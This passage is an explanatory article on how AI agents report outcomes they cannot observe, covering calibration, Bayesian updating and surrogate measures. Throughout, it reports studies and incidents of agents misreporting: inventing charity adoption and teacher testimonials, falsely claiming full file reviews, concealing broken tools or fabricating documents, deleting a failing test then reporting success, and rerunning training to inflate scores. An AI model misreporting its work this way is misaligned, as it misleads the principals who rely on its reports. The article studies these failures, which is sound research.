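# How AI agents should report outcomes they cannot observe

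## What does it mean for a goal to lie beyond what an agent can check?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to edit files, run programs and query databases, and reading the results. When it stops, it writes a final report telling its principal (the person or organisation it works for) what it did and what came of it. Often the principal wants an outcome that the agent never gets to see. Suppose a company asks an agent to raise paid subscriptions, and the agent redesigns the sign-up page. The agent's tests pass, the new page is live, and load time has fallen from 3.1 to 1.4 seconds. But the company wants more paying subscribers next quarter, and that figure isn't available when the agent writes its report.

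Next quarter's subscriptions are the downstream outcome, the result of the agent's work that the principal wants but the agent cannot check when it reports.

### From action to downstream outcome

Four links connect the agent's work to the company's goal. The action is what the agent does, in this case rewriting the page's code, running the tests and deploying the result. The output is what the action produces, here a new page at a public address. A proxy is something the agent can observe and that people read as a sign of the goal. The load time of 1.4 seconds and the passed tests are both proxies for subscriptions, whether strong or weak. The downstream outcome is the goal itself, here subscriptions. For that outcome to occur, visitors have to arrive, fill in the form, enter a card number and not cancel in the first month, and the agent observes none of this.

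Where a fact sits on this chain depends on the goal. If the company had asked for a faster page, 1.4 seconds would be the outcome, and the agent could report success.

Software can check the early links fairly well. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in digital, social, virtual and physical settings, notes that deterministic checks are strongest where the state is structured, as with database fields, test results or transaction receipts. It also lists what must hold between choosing an action and trusting its result. Someone with the authority to make the request must have made it, someone must have read it correctly, each action must be permissible under current conditions, the environment must execute the action as assumed, and someone must observe the final state and its important side effects. A fluent explanation from the agent verifies none of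 this. The list ends at the final state of the task, and the subscriptions come after that.

Agents also misreport outcomes that they could have checked but did not. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared agents' reports with the resulting state of the system. Some agents claimed success when the requested change had not happened, and others reported failure or doubt when it had. Adding a check of the end state reduced incorrect final claims by 0.28 on the paper's pooled measure, across 144 matched pairs of runs (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.38). A GPT model gained nothing from the check, apparently because its reports were already cautious enough to avoid these errors. The check works because the result of the agent's own work already exists and a tool can read it, so the finding does not carry over to a figure that will only exist in three months.

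### Why the outcome is out of reach

Several different obstacles can hide an outcome from an agent, and it is worth keeping them apart because the remedies differ.

The simplest reason an agent cannot check a goal is that the outcome has not happened yet. If the goal depends on next quarter's figure, no permission or extra effort would let the agent read that figure today. It can be checked later, but the agent's session may well have ended by then, in which case the company has to look for itself or start the agent again.

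Other outcomes already exist as data that the agent cannot open. Yesterday's sign-ups are in a billing system, which the company may have good reasons to keep an agent out of. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), an economic model of work shared between agents and people, lists extreme difficulty, prohibitive cost, and privacy or regulatory barriers as common reasons why work goes unmeasured. Access can also be partial. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) treats noisy, partial or stale tool observations as a distinct source of uncertainty, which an agent can sometimes reduce by repeating a query or consulting another source. Our agent would see sign-ups from before its own change if it relied on a dashboard that refreshes once a week.

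Now suppose the quarter is over, the agent has the billing data, and subscriptions rose by 8 percent. The company still does not know what the redesign contributed, because it never saw the same quarter with the old page. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this difficulty its standard form. Write Y_t(u) for the response of a unit u under a treatment t, and Y_c(u) for the response of the same unit under the alternative c. The causal effect of the treatment on that unit is

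Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

and nobody can observe both terms. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A fourth-grader who takes a new year-long arithmetic course will never also have spent that year on the standard one. A light switch seems different, since a person can flick it and watch the light come on. But even there the inference rests on an assumption, that the light would otherwise have stayed off, and a light that had been flickering on its own would spoil it.

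On the sign-up page, load time is like the light switch. The agent can measure the old page and then the new one under the same conditions, and can reasonably assume that nothing else cut 1.7 seconds in between. Subscriptions are like the fourth-grader, because a price cut, an advertising campaign or the time of year could also have changed them.

Holland's statistical solution is to estimate the average effect over many units instead of the effect on a single unit. If the company shows the new page to a random half of its visitors and the old page to the rest, the difference between the two subscription rates estimates the average effect of the redesign. An agent that replaced the page for everyone has no second group to compare.

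Some goals depend on what other people think or feel. If the company had asked for a page that visitors trust, the agent could have counted abandoned forms, but no database field records trust. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* makes the same point about instructions such as treating a person fairly, which people generally cannot reduce to one test. A survey would help, but the answers would be another proxy.

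An agent may also have only another agent's word for a claim, such as a message from an agent with billing access that trial sign-ups are up. As Lin and colleagues observe, an agent that accepts a confident claim from another inherits the uncertainty behind it, often without knowing where it came from. Agreement among several agents may not help much, since agents with a shared training history can make the same mistake. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) studied groups of language-model agents that each held part of the evidence. Deception by one holder of key evidence substantially undermined the group's ability to recover the truth, and honest agents sometimes kept relaying the false evidence after the deceiver had left. The paper recommends that designers separate first-hand evidence from repeated relaying. In a final report, the agent would then write "the billing agent told me that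 trials rose" rather than "trials rose".

The subscription goal combines a future date, closed data and a missing comparison. Curing one leaves the others in place.

### Four kinds of claim

A final report can contain four kinds of claim about all this, and each needs its own evidence.

| Kind of claim | On the sign-up page | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Done | "I rewrote the sign-up page and deployed it." | The tool calls that did it |
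| Checked | "The tests pass, and the page loads in 1.4 seconds, down from 3.1." | A check that ran on this version of the page, and its result |
| Expected | "Paid subscriptions will probably rise next quarter." | The base rate (how often this happens in comparable cases) and whatever sets this case apart |
| Caused | "The redesign raised paid subscriptions." | A comparison with what would have happened without it |

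It is easy to confuse doing a task with checking its result. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) extracted 20,641 claims from the final reports of coding agents. Of these, 62.7% concerned actions, 32.0% outcomes and 5.3% things the agent had not done. A reader can trace an action claim to the tool call that performed the action. An outcome claim needs a link to the action that verified it, and in the cases the researchers read by hand, that link was often missing. One agent wrote that all tests passed, but its log contained text searches over the test files and no test run. These outcomes are mostly states of the agent's own work, unlike next quarter's revenue, so they belong in the second row of the table if the agent checked them.

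*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides data analysis into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, which means predicting how things would look if the world had been different. An agent's claims about what it did and checked are description, an expected outcome is a prediction, and a causal claim is counterfactual. Predicting an outcome well doesn't establish what causes it. An earlier hospital stay may help an algorithm predict which patients will die, but it doesn't follow that hospitals should stop admitting people. Similarly, company data might show that visitors whose pages load quickly subscribe more often. That helps to predict who will subscribe, but it doesn't show whether a faster page persuades anyone, since people with fast connections may also have more money to spend.

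One sentence can combine these kinds. "The redesign will raise subscriptions" is both a forecast and a causal claim, so it can be wrong because subscriptions stay flat or because they rise for some other reason.

Agents sometimes claim more than they have checked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) classifies 339 claims that users challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 56 of these, the agent treated a real edit or an intermediate check as proof of a further effect. One agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a mock client, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that the real program would start without hanging, but it hung on the next try. Another 25 claims gave a cause that the evidence had not isolated. For example, one agent blamed an audio component for a silent player when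 its observations also fit other explanations. The sample includes only claims that users caught, so it illustrates these errors but doesn't measure how common they are. The users could also try the software immediately. A claim about next quarter's subscriptions can't be tested that way, so a company may believe a wrong one for months.

### How to grade an expected claim

Of the four kinds of claim, only the expected claim is about the future. A principal can grade it once the outcome is known, provided the claim came with a probability. Most of this grading relies on three measures.

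In a made-up example, a company has the sign-up pages for eight products redesigned. A quarter later, it records whether each product's paid subscriptions rose (y = 1) or did not (y = 0). They rose for four products, so the base rate is 0.5. On the day the work finished, three forecasters had each stated a probability p that subscriptions would rise.

| Job | y | Flat: p | (p − y)² | Sorting: p | (p − y)² | Inflated: p | (p − y)² |
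|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
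| Mean (Brier score) | | | 0.25 | | 0.1875 | | 0.30 |

A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives probability p, a fraction p come true. Flat is calibrated because it always gave 0.5 and half the cases were rises. Sorting is also calibrated, since three of its four cases at 0.75 came true and one of its four at 0.25 did. Inflated is not calibrated, because its cases at 0.9 came true three times in four and its cases at 0.7 only once in four.

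Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Here each pair is one rise and one non-rise, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 possible pairs. Sorting gives the rise a higher probability in 9 pairs, an equal one in 6 and a lower one in 1. With ties counted as half, its AUROC is (9 + 3)/16 = 0.75. Flat ties every pair and gets 0.5, the same as a coin flip. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so Inflated, which ranks the jobs exactly as Sorting does, also gets 0.75.

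The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², so lower is better, and on average a forecaster does best under it by stating what it really believes. (Some papers report 1 minus the score, which turns the direction round.) It responds to both properties at once. As Lin and colleagues recount, the score splits into a reliability term that penalises miscalibration, a resolution term that rewards separating easy cases from hard ones, and a term fixed by the base rate. For the three forecasters:

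- Flat: 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25
- Sorting: 0 − 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.1875
- Inflated: 0.1125 − 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.30

Inflated sorts the jobs as well as Sorting does and still ends up behind Flat, which knows nothing about any particular job.

Flat is the forecaster to watch for because it is perfectly calibrated but cannot help a company decide which of the eight pages to recheck. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the same warning in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, using a model that reports 0.6 for every answer and is right 60% of the time. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 on factual questions. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct ones. Measures of calibration alone cannot reveal how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones. In a toy comparison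 in *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026), calibration error is zero both for an oracle that always knows whether an answer is right and for an estimator that always says 0.5. An estimator that gives 0.75 to every correct answer and 0.25 to every wrong one has the highest calibration error, though it separates them perfectly.

Calibration and discrimination can also move in opposite directions in real agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 14 models to rate their confidence after each task. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing and work with files, calibration had improved in recent models while discrimination had mostly worsened. The agents were rating whether they had completed their own tasks, which a grader could check against an answer key.

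For downstream outcomes, grading is slower and more limited. Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, not of a single report, so the company needs many finished quarters to judge it well. The y column also records only whether subscriptions rose, not whether the redesign raised them, so an agent could forecast every rise correctly and be wrong about the cause each time. Hernán and colleagues stress that no metric computed from observational data can establish the accuracy of a causal estimate.

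## What do agents report today when success is unconfirmed?

### Claims about adoption

The sign-up page is an invented example, but agents in the AI Village have made real claims about the same kind of outcome. The Village is a public experiment in which AI agents, each with its own computer and internet access, share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. It began with four agents running for two hours a day and now has 27 running for eight, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Their goals have included reducing global poverty and creating a popular daily puzzle game, both of which depend on strangers using what the agents make. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* examines what the agents told people about this work.

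Over two weeks, four of Anthropic's 2025 Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. They made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. Most contained false statements.

For the poverty goal, Opus 4.1 had built an online screener that tells people which benefits they may be eligible for. Only one charity answered the agents' emails about it, Heifer International. It answered twice, through different representatives, and both explicitly turned the tool down. The claim then grew roughly like this:

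1. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that such a polite refusal showed Heifer had read and reviewed the tool.
2. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and that this was "social proof".
3. It wrote to other charities that Heifer found the tool valuable, and told one of them that Heifer had tested its loading speed. In fact o3, an OpenAI model in the Village, had run that test.
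4. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the screener, and mentioned one or two more charities that were supposedly about to start using it.
5. Opus 4.1, which had understood its own rejection email correctly, ended up writing that Heifer had validated the tool and was "deploying globally".

Nothing had arrived from Heifer in the meantime. Opus 4.1's memory file contained both the rejection, which was first-hand evidence, and Sonnet 4.5's note about social proof, which was another agent's interpretation. Its emails followed the note. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the models' reasoning and suggests they held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

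The emails about the puzzle game came to contain false claims without any such misleading message from another agent. Most of the models were accurate at first and became less so after five to ten emails. Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations across the country had deployed the game, and Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using it as a daily warm-up. Sonnet 3.7 invented player engagement figures and testimonials from nonexistent teachers. In its reasoning at that point, it noted only that growth figures would "demonstrate relevance".

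Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful. That is a small sample, since the Claude models often sent about that many before they drifted from the truth. However, GPT-5 also sent only seven, and it invented endorsements in them. Gemini was less reliable about the causes of its failures, blaming software bugs for problems caused by its own misplaced clicks. It also sometimes gave up on tasks it could have continued.

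These emails were promotion aimed at outsiders, and an agent that exaggerates in promotion might not do so in a final report to its principal. But some of the Village's progress reports were wrong too. Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up an Instagram page for its online shop, but a follower of the project wrote in to point out that it had done neither. Evan Ratliff, a journalist who staffed a start-up called HurumoAI with agents, also received false reports from them. One agent told him that mobile performance was up 40% when nobody had done any development work, and another announced a seven-figure investment that the company had never received. R&D World recounts that such inventions stayed in the agents' memory and that the agents later recalled them as fact.

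These cases show that agents sometimes invent adoption and growth, but we can't tell from them how often this happens, because neither the Village nor HurumoAI was a controlled experiment.

### Claims about unfinished work

False claims are easier to count when they concern the agent's own work, because the trace (the record of its tool calls and their results) can show whether they are true. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, which tests the claim that an agent has reviewed all the files it was supposed to review.

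The test has five scenarios. In three, the agent examines code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. In the other two, it checks a collection of mathematical proofs or turns a software team's backlog into a plan. Each scenario has 100 to 519 files to cover, and the files fit within every proprietary model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. No tools are broken and nothing is missing. The prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped its review, so it has an obvious place to admit gaps.

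The researchers counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool results. A judge model then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. Twelve models each did 20 runs of every scenario, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

| What happened | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
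|---|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Missed files and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left the review incomplete in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those the report was misleading because it made a false claim or didn't mention the gap. The rate of misleading reports among incomplete runs ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, so all of its misleading reports made explicit false claims. Grok-4.6 made false claims in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but left the gap unmentioned in 65.9%.

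Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether splitting up the work would help. In 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, they either required the main agent to hand substantial parts of the review to subagents (other agents working under it) or forbade it to do so. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of those with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. By these figures, misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%, because more of the work got done. One possible reason the remaining gaps were reported less often is that the main agent lacks information about what its subagents skipped. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying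 them.

To see whether this matters to the reader, the researchers had planted between one and four serious defects in each scenario, such as full card numbers stored in a database. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of these defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%, which is 1.8 times that rate. Agents that admitted gaps missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers knew that more review was needed. The exact ratios deserve some caution because these figures pool scenarios of unequal difficulty, and the proof review, where defects were hardest to spot, also had the most admissions.

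An agent can overstate what it has checked even when it has read all the material. When researchers gave a model one faulty proof and asked it to sign off, in some runs it restated the bad step correctly without mentioning the change, then certified that it had checked the argument line by line.

The researchers measured these rates in deliberately demanding scenarios, because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against generalising the rates to all agent tasks.

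### Claims about impossible work

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could not avoid the problem by doing more work, as the file-reviewing agent could have by reading the remaining files. The researchers gave agents built on 11 models 200 tasks in which something essential was broken or missing, and checked whether the final answer disclosed this. The users in these tasks never encouraged the agent to lie.

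| Obstacle | What the agent kept quiet about | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool does not work | It never read the file | 62.5% |
| The file opens but lacks the needed information | The answer did not come from the file | 76.4% |
| The requested file is unreadable, and a similarly named one sits beside it | It answered from the other file | 53.6% |
| There is no tool to download the document | The download failed | 72.1% |
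| The document to download does not exist | There was nothing to download | 60.7% |

In many cases the agent had noticed the problem, according to the logs. One agent searched for the dose of a drug, recorded that it had found none, and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. In the tasks with the nonexistent document, agents wrote a fake version, saved it under the requested name and passed it off as real 45% of the time. GPT-5 always labelled such files as synthetic. But in 62.5% of the tasks with the broken reading tool, it did not mention that the tool was broken or what source it had really used.

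How the user asks for the answer greatly affects how often agents conceal a problem. Many tasks required a strict format, such as one option from a list. When the researchers removed that requirement for three of the models, concealment rates fell from 87.5%, 95.0% and 87.5% to 47.5%, 72.5% and 52.5%. A multiple-choice format gives the agent nowhere to write "I could not open the file", and a company that has its agent fill in a "result" field may create the same pressure. Telling the same three models not to guess and to report anything unusual also reduced concealment, but they still hid the problem in 25% to 50% of cases.

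*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found lower rates with a different kind of failure. Depending on how the researchers worded the prompt, agents answered dishonestly in between 10% and 25% of cases, either by stating a value that no tool had supplied or by making up an excuse for not giving one. What mattered most was whether the tool's response stated that the call had failed. Agents that got a clear failure signal reported it honestly, and adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten.

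This may bear on downstream outcomes, where an agent usually gets no clear signal. For example, no tool returns an error when next quarter's subscription figures are missing. The agent has to notice that itself, and the agents in this experiment tended to fill in missing information when they had to do so.

### Why ordinary use gives much lower rates

Researchers at Transluce, a lab that studies the behaviour of AI systems, examined 8,600 sessions in which coding agents worked for real users (Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). Some sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. A judge model, Claude Opus 5, read each session and decided whether the agent had oversold its work, meaning that a reasonable user would think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly verified than the evidence supported. A second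 model argued against every severe verdict to filter out false positives.

Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and in 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions. In one case, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one it could not convert, then reported with a green tick that the tests were converted.

OverclaimBench's 80.4% and Transluce's 1.8% could both hold for the same agents because they cover different sets of sessions. OverclaimBench's figure covers only runs in which the agent had left work undone, whereas Transluce's covers all sessions, including the many in which the agent did the job and correctly reported it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that agents leave work undone in 50 of 1,000 ordinary sessions, mislead the user in 40 of those, and do so severely in 20. Then 80% of the incomplete sessions are misleading, and 2% of all sessions are severely misleading.

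The bar for "severe" is also high. The misconduct must be flagrant, such as inventing test results, or the consequences serious, such as putting untested code into production. The judge's instructions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describe an agent that listed a menu link under "Verified working" although it could not see the page, which was behind a login. That counts as overselling but isn't severe, so it would not be part of the 1.8%.

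Omissions are also harder to find in real sessions. OverclaimBench has an exact list of files the agent should have read, so every gap shows up automatically. A judge reading a real session has to notice what is missing from a long transcript, which Zhang reports was difficult. The 1.8% may therefore understate omissions in particular.

The tasks differ as well. Test designers look for conditions that bring out the behaviour, and Guo and colleagues made success impossible. Even with the same method, results differed eighteenfold between SWE-chat and Transluce's own sessions. The users, models and work all differed between the two, so the data don't show which of these is responsible. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found rates of false success between 13% and 89%, depending on the model, within single benchmarks.

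The agent at the company with the sign-up page always writes its final report before anyone knows the subscription figures, so success is always unconfirmed, a condition that test designers have to create. A rate that includes sessions with confirmed success would therefore be of little use to the company. A rate among unconfirmed cases would be closer to what it needs, but researchers have measured such rates only for claims about files, tools and documents.

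### Work that is hard to check

Some evidence suggests that overclaiming gets worse as work gets harder to check. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued this in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), based mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In Greenblatt's experience, the models oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished, mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard for a program to check. Their reports typically gave a long list of accomplishments with tick marks, and either left out the skipped parts or mentioned them in a limitations section without making clear that the agent had chosen to skip them.

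Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency apparent-success-seeking: the model acts in ways that make it appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other goals. Greenblatt thinks this behaviour comes from a jumble of learned habits, with no hidden plan or sabotage, and traces those habits mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training.

When Greenblatt asked a model directly whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not, which suggests that the agents could often have written a better report. Asking a separate AI to review the work helped, but the reviewer sometimes believed the write-ups too. Runs in which the agent cheated could look better than honest runs while achieving less.

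This is one expert's account of unusual work, in which agents ran for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities. Greenblatt expects the problems to be rarer when a user works closely with the agent on ordinary software, which fits the low rates from Transluce. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty, but thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as good work.

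Later in 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a related pattern under more controlled conditions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new way of training a model. Epoch measured success against a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of that technique's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

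The write-ups made the results look better than they were. After making little progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that some would score higher by chance. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 wrote that its only aim was to find checkpoints (saved versions of the model) that happened to score better. Its write-up gave the repeated runs a brief mention, covering some of the measures but not others, and Sol's left them out entirely. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing methods the models drew on.

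Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. The training runs had happened and had produced the scores, but the evidence did not support the implied claim that the new method had caused the improvement. This makes the case especially relevant to an agent that reports on revenue or adoption. If the sign-up agent watched subscriptions for eight weeks and reported only the best week, each number in its report could be accurate and the company would still learn nothing about whether the redesign had helped.

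Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In the week of Claude Fable 5.2's release in November 2026, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested it on tasks with tempting shortcuts. It cheated about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But in some of the cases where it did cheat, it said its solution used different numbers from those in its code, and the description was so convincing that peralice at first thought the grader had made a mistake. After only a couple of days' work, peralice had the impression that Fable 5.2 overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5.

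### Which claims these studies could catch

In almost every study so far, researchers have tested for overclaiming by comparing what the agent claimed with its own trace.

| Evidence | Typical claim | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tekofsky | A charity is deploying our tool | The charity's rejection, which the agent had received |
| Tekofsky | Teachers use our game every day | No source for it anywhere in the agent's records |
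| Smyth and colleagues | I reviewed every file | The lines that appeared in tool results |
| Guo and colleagues | This answer comes from your file | A tool that could not have opened it |
| Zhang | The tests are converted | The session transcript |
| Owen and Bye | My method improves training | Repeated runs in the transcript, and a comparison with earlier methods |

The AI Village is the only case here about adoption by outside users, and even there nobody measured it. Tekofsky did not survey teachers about whether any had played the puzzle game. Perhaps one had, but the agent was still wrong to say so without evidence, and its records were enough to show that it had none.

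For a claim about the future, the records are not enough. Guo and colleagues define deception in a way that makes the difficulty plain. Let g be the user's goal, τ the trace and R the final report, and let Φ be 1 if the goal appears to have been met and 0 if not. An agent deceives when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

so that the report reads as a success while the trace shows a failure. If g is "open this file and answer from it", the trace gives a definite value for the right-hand side. If g is "raise paid subscriptions next quarter", the trace contains neither success nor failure, and the comparison can't be made.

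In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce deliberately instructed its judge to leave out most such claims. The judge does not count clearly labelled estimates, and it must be cautious about a claim that the transcript neither confirms nor contradicts when checking was not the agent's job. These rules are sensible for limiting false accusations, but they also mean that the 1.8% includes few, if any, inflated forecasts.

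An agent could read every file, run every test, report all of this accurately, and then add a made-up prediction that the new page will raise subscriptions by 15 percent. OverclaimBench would still record a complete and honest review, and Transluce's judge would probably find nothing severe to report.

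## How much does a passed check say about revenue or adoption?

The trace cannot show whether a forecast about subscriptions is correct, but an agent can observe some evidence about it. Suppose the agent that rebuilt the sign-up page finds, a week after launch, that more visitors are clicking "Subscribe" than before. Clicks are a proxy for paid subscriptions, so the increase makes a rise in paid subscriptions more likely. We can calculate how much more likely with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

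### From a rise in clicks to a probability

The calculation uses three invented numbers. The base rate is 15%, the share of comparable redesigns that raise paid subscriptions. The proxy, an early rise in clicks, follows 80% of the redesigns that raise subscriptions. It also follows 30% of those that don't, perhaps because regular visitors are curious about a new page.

Now imagine 1,000 such redesigns. Of the 150 that work, 120 show an early rise in clicks. Of the 850 that don't work, 255 show one too. That makes 375 redesigns with a rise, of which 120 work, or 32%. As a formula:

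P(works | rise) = (0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.85) = 0.12 / 0.375 = 0.32

The rise in clicks more than doubles the probability that the redesign works, but failure is still about twice as likely as success. An agent that wrote "the redesign will probably raise subscriptions" would be claiming too much. An agent can easily make this mistake by confusing the 80% probability that clicks rise if the redesign works with the probability that the redesign works if clicks rise. If clicks had not risen, the probability that the redesign works would be 30/625, or about 5%.

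A proxy's value as evidence depends on how much more often it appears with success than with failure. Here that ratio is 0.80/0.30, or about 2.7, but for the agent's software tests it is close to 1. Companies rarely launch a page that fails its tests, so nearly every launched redesign has passed them, whether or not it raises subscriptions. If 99% of the successes and 99% of the failures passed, a pass would leave the probability of success at 15%. A failed test would be more informative, since people can't subscribe through a broken form.

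Several proxies can make a stronger case than one, but only if they don't all respond to the same thing. Suppose the agent also sees visitors spending longer on the page, a sign with the same 80% and 30% rates. Applying the ratio of 2.7 again would raise the probability to 56%, but this is valid only if the two signs occur independently among redesigns that work and also among those that don't. A well-aimed advertisement could bring in interested visitors who both click more and stay longer, in which case the second sign would add little.

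### How often do product changes succeed?

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which the agent can't learn from its session. But some companies that run many A/B tests, which randomly show users either the old or the new version of something, have published how often their ideas succeed. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects several of these figures. The last column below combines them with the invented click rates.

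| Where the changes were tested | Date of source | Changes that succeeded | Probability of success after a rise in clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2009 | 33% | 57% |
| Bing | 2014 | 15% | 32% |
| Google Ads, Booking.com, Netflix | 2007–2020 | 10% | 23% |
| Airbnb search | 2022 | 8% | 19% |

At Microsoft, about another third of the ideas made no significant difference and the remaining third made things worse.

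Kohavi and colleagues describe the figures as ballpark estimates, because companies count successes differently and nobody knows the true rates. Success means improving the company's chosen overall measure, which might not be revenue. The figures are also old and come from large companies whose teams had probably already found the easy improvements. A small firm with a badly designed sign-up page might have a much higher success rate.

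The rate is far higher in the 318 past A/B tests that *Squoosh Bench* (2026) uses to evaluate UX-1, a system that forecasts the results of website tests. The new version won 137 of them (43%), the original won 113, and 68 were inconclusive. UX-1 favoured 126 of the new versions, of which 118 had won, so its favourable forecasts were right 94% of the time. The paper warns that this figure depends on how often a team's changes win. UX-1 favoured 86% of the new versions that won and 4% of those that did not. With the same error rates at a company where only 10% of changes succeed, a favourable forecast would be right about 68% of the time.

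An agent should therefore use the company's own record of past changes if it can get one. If it can't, a range is more honest than a single number. With base rates from 8% to 33%, the rise in clicks supports a probability anywhere from 19% to 57%, and that range still depends on the invented click rates.

### When can a proxy stand in for the outcome?

Researchers sometimes want a short-term measure that can replace the outcome. Medical researchers call such a measure a surrogate endpoint. For example, a cancer trial may measure tumour size because survival data would take years to collect.

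The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for surrogates in 1989. Let W be the treatment, S the surrogate, Y the outcome and X whatever is known about each person beforehand. The criterion is

W ⊥ Y | S, X

which means that among people with the same S and the same X, the treatment makes no further difference to the distribution of Y. For clicks to meet it, visitors who clicked on the new page would have to be as likely to end up paying as similar visitors who clicked on the old one. A bigger, brighter button could easily break this condition by drawing clicks from people who have little interest in subscribing. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give a similar example. If past advertisements were informative, clicks on them went along with purchases, but a clickbait advertisement can raise clicks without making anyone want the product.

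Their remedy is to combine several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome, which they call a surrogate index. An analyst uses past data to learn how the short-term measures relate to the outcome, then predicts the outcome for everyone in a new experiment and compares the average prediction in the treated and control groups. In the simplest case, this is a multiplication. Suppose that in past data each extra free trial went with 0.3 extra paid subscriptions three months later. If a new page produces 2 more trials per 100 visitors than the old one, the predicted gain is 0.6 paid subscriptions per 100 visitors.

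The method is valid under three assumptions:

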